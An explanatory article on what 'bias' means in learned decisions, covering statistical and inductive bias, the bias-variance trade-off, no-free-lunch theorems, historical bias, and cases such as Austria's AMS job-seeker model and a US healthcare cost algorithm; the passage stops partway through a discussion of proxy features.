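# What "bias" means in decisions learned from data, human and machine

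## How decisions are learned from data and where the word "bias" comes in

Bias, in its everyday sense, is an unfair leaning for or against someone or something. The word has narrower meanings in statistics, psychology, law and computer science, and these do not agree. The disagreement matters most when someone uses past cases to make decisions about people. For example, a bank grants a loan because similar borrowers repaid, or a university admits an applicant because similar students did well. Computer programs now make or guide many such decisions, and critics call many of these programs biased. Loan officers and admissions tutors faced the same criticism long before the programs existed.

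A *data-driven decision system* is anything that uses past cases to decide new ones. A credit-scoring program is one, and so is a loan officer with thirty years' experience.

### The steps of a learned decision

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) follows one example throughout, a university that wants to predict "student success" from the records of earlier students, as many universities now do. The process falls into roughly six steps, though accounts divide it differently. Fazelpour and Danks use four stages, while *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) names seven sources of harm between the collection of data and the use of the finished system.

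The university first has to decide what to predict. "Which students will succeed?" is too vague for a computer, so the university must choose something it can count, such as grades or salary after graduation. This choice can matter a lot. Suppose that students from minority groups face extra difficulties in their first year but have mostly overcome them by the second. A model that predicts first-year grades will then rate these students lower than one that predicts second-year grades. If the university uses the predictions to award places or financial aid, choosing first-year grades is enough to put these students at a disadvantage.

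Next, the university collects the cases. Each case is a row of facts, which data scientists call *features*, about one past student, such as school grades, hours of paid work, home address and courses taken. Which students are included depends on how the university collects the data. If it hands out a questionnaire at the counselling service, it will get little data on students who never go there, and its model will probably do worse on them.

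Each row also needs a *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train the system to predict. If the labels come from lecturers' informal assessments, the system learns to predict what lecturers think of students, which may not match what the students achieved. A *proxy label* is a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters, as grades stand in for learning. Some labels are missing because the university cannot know how the applicants it turned away would have done. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

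To fit a rule, a learning algorithm uses the labelled cases to pick, from a large family of possible rules, one whose predictions come close to the labels. If *x* is a student's features, *y* the label and *f* the rule, the algorithm looks for the *f* that minimizes the average penalty for the gap between *f(x)* and *y* across all the past students.

Suppose a rule uses one feature, whether a student worked long hours in a paid job. Of 200 past students who did, 60 failed a first-year course, and of the 800 who did not, 80 failed. If the penalty is the square of the gap between prediction and outcome, the best rule assigns a 30 per cent risk to every student in the first group and 10 per cent to every student in the second. Real models use many more features, and developers check them on cases left out of the fitting. The penalty can also be chosen to suit the decision. A university that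 worries most about overlooking a student in trouble can penalise that mistake more heavily than a needless offer of help, and it will get a different rule from the same records. Fazelpour and Danks point out that arguments about "algorithmic bias" are nearly always about the fitted rule, which they call the model, rather than the learning algorithm that produced it.

The university then applies the rule to a new student who works long hours, and the rule gives her a 30 per cent risk of failing. This is sensible only if she resembles the earlier students in the ways that matter. A model that works at a small private university in the United States may predict badly at a large public one in China.

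The last step is to act on the risk score. Two universities might use the same rule and get the same score of 30 per cent for a student, but one might offer her a tutor while the other turns down her application. A group with high scores gains from the first policy and loses from the second.

People can also misinterpret the model. An administrator may use it to find students with low grades, not knowing that it predicts who will drop out. Or she may see that students in advanced courses tend to succeed, and so push struggling students into those courses. That would be a mistake, because a feature can predict an outcome without causing it. The university's actions will also change next year's records, which somebody will use to fit the next rule.

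### People who learn from experience

An admissions tutor who has read applications for twenty years goes through much the same steps. She wants to predict whether an applicant will cope. She remembers past cases, has some idea of how each turned out, and has a sense of which signs matter. She uses that sense to decide on the next application. The selective labels problem affects her too, since she never found out what became of the people she rejected. Her cases and her rule, unlike a machine's, are not written down for others to inspect, and she may be mistaken about both.

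In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) compares people with a computer program using an invented example. Mary applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics, and all three reject her.

- Mr. T, the first evaluator, has written a series of books arguing that women are naturally worse than men at abstract, logical thinking.
- Ms. O, the second, professes egalitarian principles. Mary just seems less suitable to her, for reasons that she does not spell out and that would not survive questioning.
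- MatGPT, the third, is a computer program. Its developers trained it on past admissions, with labels recording which of the accepted students went on to successful careers in mathematics.

All three get from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", but in different ways. Mr. T has a belief that he can state and defend. Ms. O automatically associates women with being bad at mathematics, without being aware of it. MatGPT computes how similar Mary is to the successful students in its records, most of whom are men, and has neither a belief nor an association like theirs.

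It is an open question how far the likeness between people and machines goes, and whether both inherit bias from their data in the same way. Johnson thinks the common pattern is worth studying, but warns that a program and a judge can give the same description of the same person through quite different reasoning. Psychologists measure human bias with tests such as the implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair one category with another. Abeba Birhane, in her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, warns that researchers who apply these tests to machines uncritically can mislead themselves, because human cognition and algorithmic systems differ in kind.

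### How the word reached computing

The complaint is older than the term. Birhane, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, traces it to Joseph Weizenbaum, who helped computerise the Bank of America in the 1950s and argued that computers let large institutions entrench their existing structures. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Langdon Winner criticised the idea that technology is a neutral tool.

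In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum defined a computer system as biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A payroll program that rounds everyone's wages down by a penny is not biased in this sense, because its error is systematic but singles nobody out. The definition also excludes a typing slip that leads a lender to unfairly refuse one applicant a loan, because the error is not systematic.

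Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biases by where they come from. *Preexisting bias* comes from social institutions and practices, and exists before anyone builds the system. In the student example, it would enter through the cases and the labels. *Technical bias* comes from technical constraints. Suppose the university's software lists at-risk students alphabetically and shows only the first twenty. A student named Young may then never get a call, although nobody meant to harm her. *Emergent bias* appears only in use, as when the American model is used in China. The three types help somewhat to locate a fault, but they are less help in deciding whether there is one, because that depends on what counts as unfair.

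Two decades later the word was in the newspapers, partly because of a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into a program that predicts which defendants will reoffend. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) complained that people were using "bias" sometimes as a description and sometimes as an accusation, and were misunderstanding each other as a result. They returned to an older, more neutral sense, in which bias is "deviation from a standard". An estimate can deviate from the true value in a population, a judgment from a moral norm, and a procedure from the law. This is adequate as a working definition, although philosophers still dispute whether all biases have something deeper in common.

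The definition drops Friedman and Nissenbaum's requirement of unfairness, so it covers much more. In an example from Danks and London, whether a self-driving car is biased depends on the standard used. Its developers trained it only in Pittsburgh but intend to sell it throughout the United States. The car may have no bias relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to driving in the whole country because it has picked up local habits.

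Their other example comes from the labour market. In the figures that Danks and London used, women were 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. The gaps have lasted. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, the shares in 2025 were 10.9 per cent of 168,000 aerospace engineers and 97.3 per cent of 203,000 speech-language pathologists. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns against strict comparison with other years, since a government shutdown prevented it from collecting data for October 2025.)

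If the standard is the make-up of the population, which is about half women, both occupations are heavily biased, speech pathology slightly more than aerospace engineering. Few people who worry about bias at work have speech pathology in mind. They are applying a moral standard, and the percentages alone don't settle whether an occupation meets it. Danks and London argue that judging this would require a clear account of how jobs ought to be distributed, as well as facts beyond the number of men and women in each occupation. One such fact is that employers have a record of discriminating against women and no comparable record of discriminating against men, so a shortage of women is better evidence of wrongdoing than a shortage of men. Something objectionable may still be keeping men out of speech pathology.

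Danks and London call both gaps "statistical biases". Statisticians usually reserve that phrase for the average error of an estimator, so *disparity* is a safer word for a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unjust.

### Three questions to ask of the word

On this account, just calling an algorithm biased conveys very little. Danks and London describe the bare accusation as "uninformative" because it leaves out which norm is at issue, where the deviation came from, how large it is and whether anyone should object to it. Their complaint suggests testing a claim of bias by whether a listener can learn from it which standard the result broke, at which step things went wrong, and who should now do what.

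The answers can vary widely, as in Mary's three rejections. Mr. T breaks the moral standard that evaluators should judge applicants on their merits by applying a rule he held before he opened her file. The department can take him off admissions. Ms. O breaks the same standard but would sincerely deny it, and nobody can tell at which step she went wrong without studying many of her decisions. The department might hide applicants' names from her or make her write down her reasons.

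MatGPT is a harder case. Most of the successful mathematicians in its records are men, which could have happened in more than one way. Suppose that departments had admitted 900 men and 100 women, and that half of each group had successful careers. The records would then show 450 successful men and 50 successful women. A program that scores applicants by their likeness to past successes could mark Mary down for being a woman, even though the women in its records succeeded at the same rate as the men. The fault would be in how the rule was fitted, and the developers could fix it by having the program compare success rates.

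Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 women had succeeded, because senior mathematicians would not supervise or hire them. The lower prediction for women would then match accurate records. Whether the program has broken any standard depends on whether the department wanted to forecast careers in mathematics as they are or to judge who deserves a place. The developers could have the program predict a different label, if the department can think of a better one, but they could not make anyone supervise or hire the women admitted.

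## Statistical bias and the assumptions every learner needs

In the first version of Mary's case, the program underestimated women's success, and in the second its prediction was accurate. Statisticians use "bias" for a particular kind of error. Computer scientists also use it for the assumptions a learner needs before it can predict anything.

The *statistical bias* of an estimator, meaning any procedure that turns data into a guess at some quantity, is the difference between its average result and the true value:

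bias = E(estimate) − true value

E is the expected value, the average over all the data sets the procedure might have received. A bathroom scale that reads 2 kilos too heavy every morning has a bias of 2 kilos. Another scale reads 2 kilos too heavy on half the mornings and 2 kilos too light on the rest. It is wrong every day but has no bias, because its errors average to zero.

What the second scale has is *variance*, the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. Its variance is 4, and the first scale's is 0. If we score each scale by its average squared distance from the truth, both get 4 and are equally bad. The general formula is

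average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Noise is the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, points out that noise remains even for someone who knows the true relation between features and outcomes. Two students with identical records may get different results because one of them fell ill on exam day. The scales have no noise term because the weight each one measures is fixed.

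This sum holds for squared error. Many decisions are yes or no, though, and how to split their error is less settled. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds significant shortcomings in each earlier version for yes/no errors and offers a more general definition.

### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

Suppose the true value of something is 1, and a researcher who doesn't know this has an unbiased measurement of it with a variance of 1. She halves whatever number she gets. Her average result is 0.5, so her bias is −0.5. But halving the numbers also halves their spread, which cuts the variance to a quarter.

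| | Bias | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement as it stands | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement halved | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The biased estimate has half the error of the unbiased one, but only because the true value is small. If it were 3, halving the measurement would produce a bias of −1.5 and an error of 2.5, much worse than leaving the measurement alone. Halving reduces the error when the true value lies between about −1.7 and 1.7, so the researcher is in effect assuming that the true value is fairly close to zero.

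Modellers often make this kind of bet. Say that only four of the university's past students came from a certain small school, and two of them failed. The raw failure rate is 50 per cent, against 14 per cent for all 1,000 students in the earlier example. Four cases are weak evidence, so a sensible modeller might lower the estimate to about 20 per cent. If students from that school really fail half the time, this procedure will underestimate their risk on average. Across many small schools, though, its estimates will probably be closer to the truth than the raw rates.

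The usual way to do this in machine learning is *regularization*, which adds a penalty for large parameters to the error that the algorithm minimizes. If the penalty is too small, a few unusual cases can change the model substantially. If it is too large, it pulls all the parameters towards zero regardless of the data. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London cite regularization as a bias that developers choose deliberately, and often rightly.

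*AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) argues that extra bias tends to help when data are scarce or noisy, or when new cases may not resemble the old ones. Even then, it cautions, a badly chosen bias can add more error than it removes. The paper also argues that bias has no value in itself, so modellers should switch to a model with less bias and no more variance if one becomes available.

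In the textbook *bias-variance trade-off*, a model's bias falls and its variance rises as it becomes more flexible, so error on new cases first drops and then climbs in a U-shaped curve. Large neural networks often don't follow this curve. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) reports measurements in which both bias and variance fell as the networks got bigger. In many models, error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the formula still holds because the variance term can shrink again in very large models. The trade-off is a common pattern and a useful warning, but reducing variance doesn't always increase bias.

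### Sampling bias and the car from Pittsburgh

*Sampling bias* is error that arises because the cases collected do not represent the population of interest. The self-driving car that learned only in Pittsburgh is a simple example because it raises no question of rights. Suppose 60 per cent of Pittsburgh drivers let an oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light changes, but only 10 per cent of drivers nationwide do (the figures are invented). The car's estimate will be about 60 per cent, which is right for Pittsburgh but has a statistical bias of 50 percentage points as an estimate for the United States.

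More driving in Pittsburgh will reduce the variance, but the car's estimate will still converge on the wrong number. To correct it, the developers need to drive somewhere else.

Using the car in Britain, where people drive on the left, would be a different mistake, like using the American university's model in China. Danks and London would blame the training data only if the developers had intended the car for the whole world.

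Sampling bias can be harder to spot than this. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges its fund managers by the funds it still runs. Banks often close their worst funds or merge them into others, so the surviving funds make the managers look better than they were. The paper also describes Street Bump, an app that used the motion sensors in people's phones to report bad roads to the city. It collected less data from neighbourhoods where fewer people had smartphones. Another example in the paper is a New Zealand passport system that rejected an Asian man's photograph because his eyes were supposedly closed. Its developers may have trained it on too few pictures of Asian men.

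Sampling bias is one cause of statistical bias, but either can occur without the other. The researcher who halved her measurements got a biased estimate from sound data. And if Pittsburgh drivers stop at red lights as often as other Americans do, the car's unrepresentative sample won't bias its estimate of how often Americans stop.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Even with a perfectly representative, error-free sample, the university could not determine from the data alone what to predict for a new kind of student. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). By "bias" he meant anything, other than fit with the training cases, that leads a learner to choose one generalization over another. Computer scientists now call this *inductive bias* to distinguish it from other kinds.

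A small example shows why learners need it. Say that the university records three yes/no features for each student, and that the features fully determine whether the student passes. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible kinds of student. A rule has to assign "pass" or "fail" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The university has seen four kinds so far:

| Works long hours | Lives at home | Has a scholarship | Result |
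|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Passed |
| No | Yes | No | Passed |
| Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Yes | Yes | No | Failed |

Each row rules out half of the remaining rules, which takes the count from 256 to 128, 64, 32 and then 16. Those 16 rules agree about the four kinds of student in the table and cover every possible combination of answers for the other four kinds.

Now a student applies who works long hours and has a scholarship. The other students who worked long hours failed. Their records fit a rule that all such students fail, but they fit equally well with a rule that such students fail unless they have a scholarship. Of the 16 rules that fit all the records, eight predict that she will fail and eight that she will pass. The split is the same for every other unseen kind of student. A learner that relies only on the records has no reason to favor either outcome, so it cannot predict.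 Philosophers call this gap underdetermination, and some of them define bias by it.

More data would solve the university's problem in this toy case, since four more rows would complete the table. But with 20 yes/no features there are more than a million kinds of student, and 1,000 records can cover at most 1,000 of them, so almost every applicant could be of a kind that isn't in the records.

The learner needs an assumption before it can predict. If it assumes that the result depends on at most one feature, it has only eight rules to consider, and the only one that fits the table is that students fail if and only if they work long hours. The learner then predicts that the applicant will fail. The assumption might be false. Among the 16 rules that fit the records, one is right about all four unseen kinds of student and one is wrong about all four. An assumption that picked out the second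 would be worse than refusing to predict, as Waters and Honenberger point out.

The learner could instead keep all 256 rules and prefer whichever fits the records using the fewest features. It would make the same prediction about the applicant. If she then passed, a learner limited to one-feature rules would have no rule left that fitted, but this one could move on to a two-feature rule. Computer scientists call excluding some rules a restriction bias and favoring some rules over others a preference bias.

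People are in the same position. The admissions tutor has never met this exact applicant and must decide which earlier applicants are relevant. In *How to Shift Bias*, Turney suggests that instinct and learning lie on a single scale, where instinct is strongly biased learning and what we usually call learning is weakly biased. He doubts that complex animals ever reach either end.

Nobody would call some of the assumptions Mitchell had in mind prejudiced, such as factual knowledge of the subject or a preference for simple rules. Waters and Honenberger object that "bias" has a very thin sense here. A choice that goes beyond the training cases may be entirely reasonable given what else the modeller knows. If she knows from other universities that scholarships make no difference to exam results, she has evidence for ignoring them, even though that evidence isn't in the training data.

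### Do large neural networks escape?

Today's largest models can look like counterexamples, because they learn from text, images and sound with much the same design, and apparently without anyone specifying their assumptions. A well-known 2017 experiment seems to show that they can fit almost any rule. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of pictures with random ones and trained neural networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks also did well on new pictures.

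The networks can therefore represent a huge range of rules, including useless ones, so a restriction bias cannot explain their success. They must have some preference among the many rules that fit the data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces much of this behaviour with a far simpler model, a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. Given points on a straight line, the model could fit many other curves through them, but it fits the line because the line has the smallest penalty.

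Researchers disagree about why a preference for simplicity works so well. Wilson thinks decades-old theory already explains it. If a model fits its training data and also compresses into a small file, there is a proven limit on how badly it is likely to do on new cases of the same sort. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find existing theory insufficient. Classical results concern the simplicity of a whole class of rules, and the three researchers know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like ordinary good method.

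Wilson's limit is a guarantee for a model that turns out to be both compact and accurate on its training data. It doesn't explain why compact models should fit the world, which seems to be what worries Sterkenburg and colleagues. Neither side thinks the networks learn without assumptions.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

The counting argument shows that a learner needs some assumption. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which concern whether any assumption is better than the rest.

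*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with someone who tries to predict each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method, such as "always predict tasty" or "predict the opposite of yesterday", is right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. If all eight histories count equally, every method is right half the time, no better than tossing a coin.

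The theorems extend this to learning in general. Every algorithm has the same error on unseen cases when averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. On this average, a modeller who tests several algorithms on held-out cases and keeps the best does no better than one who keeps the worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who have the same favourite algorithms but end up with different hypotheses. Without some assumption about the world, there is no basis for preferring either hypothesis.

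This doesn't imply that all learning algorithms are equally good, though people sometimes read it that way. Wolpert himself denied that they are equally good in practice. The average counts every labelling equally, which amounts to assuming that each unseen case is a coin toss, unaffected by earlier cases. No method can learn under that assumption, so they all tie. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert gave no good reason for counting labellings equally, and that critics were wrong to accept the burden of proving that the world is more orderly.

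They keep a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on the averaging. Any method that relies on data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. They add that many standard algorithms don't rely on data alone, because the user also supplies a family of rules to search. A proof can then show that, given enough data, the algorithm will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best one in that family. The user has to judge whether the family contains a good rule.

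*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that people commonly defend an assumption by pointing out that it has worked before. But expecting it to keep working is itself a prediction from past cases, which needs its own assumption. In practice, animals and machines often learn well, so at least some of their assumptions must suit the world they live in. It would take a separate argument to show that a learner's assumptions must be unfair to anyone.

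### How the two biases come apart

Inductive bias is an assumption that a learner brings to the data, and statistical bias is a kind of error in its results. More inductive bias may or may not mean more statistical bias, depending on whether the assumption is right.

Someone who ignores the measurements and always answers "1" has the strongest possible inductive bias, because no evidence will change her answer. Yet for the earlier quantity, whose true value is 1, her statistical bias and variance are both zero. If the true value changes to 5, she will still answer "1", and her statistical bias will be −4.

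Turney finds the same pattern in a small mathematical model of learning. The strongest inductive bias gives the least statistical bias when it is correct and the most when it is incorrect. A learner in the model with no inductive bias, which simply repeats the 0 or 1 labels in its records, can still be statistically biased. If one label in ten is wrong and the true answer is 0, every wrong label is a 1. The errors all go the same way, so the learner's average answer is 0.1 and its statistical bias is also 0.1.

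Dietterich and Kong's *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms* proposes using statistical bias to help diagnose problems with an algorithm's assumptions, which is possible because the two are separate. A modeller can train the same algorithm on many different samples and compare the resulting models. If they all err in the same direction, the algorithm's assumptions probably don't suit the problem. If they disagree widely, the assumptions are probably too weak for the amount of data.

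Neither definition mentions people, groups or justice, and both apply to bathroom scales and oatmeal. A university could predict, with no statistical bias, how much money each applicant's family would donate, and then admit only the applicants whose families would give the most. Most people would think that unjust, however accurate the predictions were. A bus company's app might predict every arrival a minute early so that passengers don't miss the bus. Its estimates would be statistically biased, but nobody would have grounds for complaint.

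Danks and London describe cases where people might want statistical bias for moral reasons. Developers of a healthcare allocation program might train it on data showing the distribution they hope for, instead of the existing one, to avoid perpetuating a bad state of affairs. An autonomous weapon might have a module that stops it from firing at apparent enemy fighters near a protected historical site. The module would be intended to make the weapon's decisions deviate from those it would otherwise make.

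## Historical bias in accurate data

In Danks and London's healthcare example, the developers' original records might correctly show who got treatment and who did not. But if some patients got less treatment than they should have, a program that learns the pattern will repeat it.

*Historical bias* is past or present injustice that accurate data record and a system then carries forward. Suresh and Guttag call it "a normative concern with the state of the world", and it can exist even when developers have sampled the right people and measured everything correctly. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Showing five women in 100 pictures would match that figure but might also strengthen the idea that running a company is a man's job. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women.

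Google may have made its results more biased in the statistician's sense. The 5 per cent figure can't show whether the change is an improvement, and Suresh and Guttag think the people affected should have a say in that judgment.

### Bad samples, bad labels and an unjust world

Historical bias is easy to confuse with two other faults. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's program for rating job candidates rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the program's ratings don't change.

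The smile detector had too few women to learn from, which is sampling bias. The colleague's program had a bad label, because it learned from ratings of earlier candidates by people who may have marked women down. More ratings from the same people would repeat the problem.

Suppose the colleague replaces the ratings with something he can measure exactly, such as whether each person was still with the company after five years. If women left more often because their managers passed them over for promotion, the program will still favor men, much as MatGPT did when senior mathematicians would not supervise or hire women. If the company wants to know who will stay, the sample and the label are both sound, so further work on the data will not remove the gap between men and women.

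### The Austrian employment service's algorithm

In October 2018, Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), announced that a computer model would sort job seekers into three groups. In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the model from official documents. It forecast each person's chance of getting at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their chance of getting at least 180 days in the next two years.

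- Group A had a short-term chance of 66 per cent or more. The AMS expected these people to find work without much help.
- Group C had a long-term chance of 25 per cent or less. They would get less support from the AMS, which would send them to an outside organisation.
- Group B was everyone else, and most of the money for training would go to them.

The AMS justified this by saying that, in its experience, expensive programmes did little for the job prospects of groups A and C.

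The model was a logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a number of points, adds them up to a total *s*, and turns the total into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A contractor calculated the points from the records of earlier job seekers. In the version that became public, women lost 0.14 points. The Austrian online magazine Kontrast.at lists other deductions of 0.15 for care duties, 0.67 for a health impairment and 0.70 for being over 50. A completed apprenticeship added 0.27. Only women could lose points for care duties. The AMS explained that in its data these duties had hardly any effect on men's prospects.

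Even a deduction as small as 0.14 can change the group of someone near a cut-off. Suppose both the short-term and long-term forecasts use it. A man with a 68 per cent short-term chance goes into group A, while a woman with the same record scores about 65 per cent and goes into group B, where she can get more help than he can. A man with a 26 per cent long-term chance stays in group B, while a woman with the same record scores about 23 per cent and goes into group C.

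So the deduction helps some women and harms others. *Bias does not equal bias* (Lopez, 2021) notes that the model could place someone with a single disadvantage in the well-funded middle group and someone with several, such as a woman over 50 with care duties and a non-EU passport, below it. The model would concentrate help on people who were only slightly disadvantaged.

The AMS said the model captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Women did find work less often than men with otherwise identical entries, and a forecast that ignored this would be less accurate. The AMS also stressed that its advisers would make the final decisions.

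Allhutter and colleagues doubt that the model was as objective as this suggests. It treated women as one group, although employers in some sectors prefer women. It divided all occupations into only "production" and "service". The law let the AMS collect data on how employers recruit, but the model didn't use any. If employers were turning women down, this appeared in the model as low scores for the women.

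The legal dispute was about data protection. In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021, mainly because it found no adequate legal basis for this kind of profiling. A court overturned the ban that December, but the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), annulled that ruling. In September 2025 the lower court again sided with the AMS, reasoning that advisers could override the score, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025).

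The AMS had already deleted the data and the model in autumn 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, put the loss at about 2.5 million euros. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, he has no plans to revive the model and thinks that anyone building such a tool today would probably use AI instead of regression. The reported grounds for both the ban and the final ruling concern data protection, so the case did not settle whether the deduction for women was unjust.

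Lopez uses the AMS model to separate three kinds of bias in data. *Technical bias* is measurement error that social inequality did not cause, as when a thermometer hangs next to a radiator. The AMS model had technical bias in 2020 because its records came from before the pandemic and described a labour market that no longer existed. *Socio-technical bias* is measurement error that inequality did cause. Lopez's example is the AMS's gender field, which allowed only "male" and "female" although Austrian law recognised more options. *Societal bias* is inequality that the data record accurately, and Lopez classifies the model's deduction for women as this kind. Societal bias is close to what Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. However, Lopez ties inequality to the characteristics that a country's discrimination law protects, so a deduction for poor schooling doesn't count as undesirable under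 this definition.

Better data or a better label can, in principle, repair technical and socio-technical bias. Lopez argues that they can't repair societal bias, because a model that predicts the labour market has to reflect what happens there. The AMS could have kept the same model but used its scores differently, giving the most help to group C.

### When spending stands in for need

In a case that at first looks similar, American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to find patients who needed extra care, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

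Patients in the top 3 per cent of scores automatically qualified for the extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would have been 46.5 per cent if equally sick patients had been equally likely to qualify.

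The program did not use race. It predicted patients' costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Spending was the proxy label for need, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

The spending records were accurate and would have suited an insurer that only wanted to forecast its bills. But they were an inaccurate measure of illness, and the size of the error differed between groups. Lopez therefore classes this as socio-technical bias, which a better label can repair.

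Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training new models on the same patients. When a model predicted cost, 14 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. When a model predicted the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 27 per cent. They then worked with the program's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost, which removed 84 per cent of the excess illness among Black patients at the same score. These results came from reruns on existing records, so they don't measure how many patients later got better care.

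In the month the study appeared, New York State's regulators wrote to the program's owner, UnitedHealth Group, asking it to stop using the program unless it could show that the results were not discriminatory. In 2021 Obermeyer and several colleagues published a guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which tells organisations to begin by comparing what their program predicts with what they want to know.

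An employment service allocating training places needs to know how much a course would improve each person's chances of finding work, but the AMS model predicted only the chances themselves. Suppose a course would raise one job seeker's chance of work from 60 to 65 per cent and another's from 20 to 40. The second person has the lower score but would gain four times as much. The AMS believed that people in group C gained little, but the model's forecasts were not evidence for this. Part of what Lopez calls societal bias may therefore have been a badly chosen label.

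### Jobs and genders in language

Language also contains accurate records of an unequal world. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan studied *word vectors*, lists of numbers that a program computes for each word from the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The study used vectors computed from 840 billion words and symbols of web text.

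For each of 50 occupations, the researchers measured how much closer its vector was to female words such as "she" and "woman" than to male ones. They compared the result with the percentage of workers in that occupation in the United States who were women. The program had been given no employment figures, yet the correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be perfect.

The same vectors placed names common among white Americans closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans. No employment or census data supports that association, so it looks more like prejudice in the people who wrote the text than a fact about the people named. A method that picks up real occupational shares can evidently also pick up prejudice.

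Language models can also exaggerate real gender imbalances in jobs. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) tested four models on sentences in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two workers, such as a doctor and a nurse. The models were three to six times more likely to choose the worker whose job fitted the stereotype. Their choices were more lopsided than both the official job statistics and people's impressions of who does which job.

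*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025) found that when ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men. Census data show no such systematic age gap in the American workforce. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies and may behave differently, but the results are a reason to check the figures before accepting that a model merely reflects the world.

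### Features that carry group membership

Developers commonly respond to such gaps by removing group membership from the inputs. This often fails, as it did with the healthcare program. Other inputs, called *proxy features*, can carry information about group membership without naming the group. Allhutter and colleagues suspected that the AMS's rating of each regional labour market could be a proxy for ethnicity, since the people registered at some offices might mostly belong to ethnic minorities. If developers remove one proxy feature, the algorithm tends to use another that predicts almost as well.

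Johnson adds a fourth evaluator to Mary's story to show that people can do this too. Dr. R judges applicants only by standardised test scores and avoids seeing anything that would reveal their gender. Mary's scores are low, so he rejects her. He doesn't share Mr. T's belief about women or Ms. O's automatic association. But suppose women score lower because they have less access to test preparation. Johnson suggests that Dr. R's method could then be biased against women, because unequal treatment outside his office explains whom he rejects.

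Almost everything correlates with gender or race to some extent, so we need to explain when a feature counts as a proxy. Johnson calls this the hard proxy problem, and Hellman (2025) compares several answers to it in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*.

Under one statistical definition, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. Suppose a life insurer may not use genetic information, but its algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a certain genetic disease. In this invented example, 20 per cent of people with the gene make a claim, as do 5 per cent of people without it, whether or not they are in the group. If 90 per cent of the group's members have the gene, 18.5 per cent of members make a claim. Membership is a proxy because it would not improve the prediction if the insurer already knew who had the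 gene.

Hellman objects that this test misses postcodes. A bank's algorithm that uses postcodes to predict loan repayment may exclude many Black and Latino borrowers. But postcodes would still predict repayment among borrowers of a single race, because they also reflect income and wealth.

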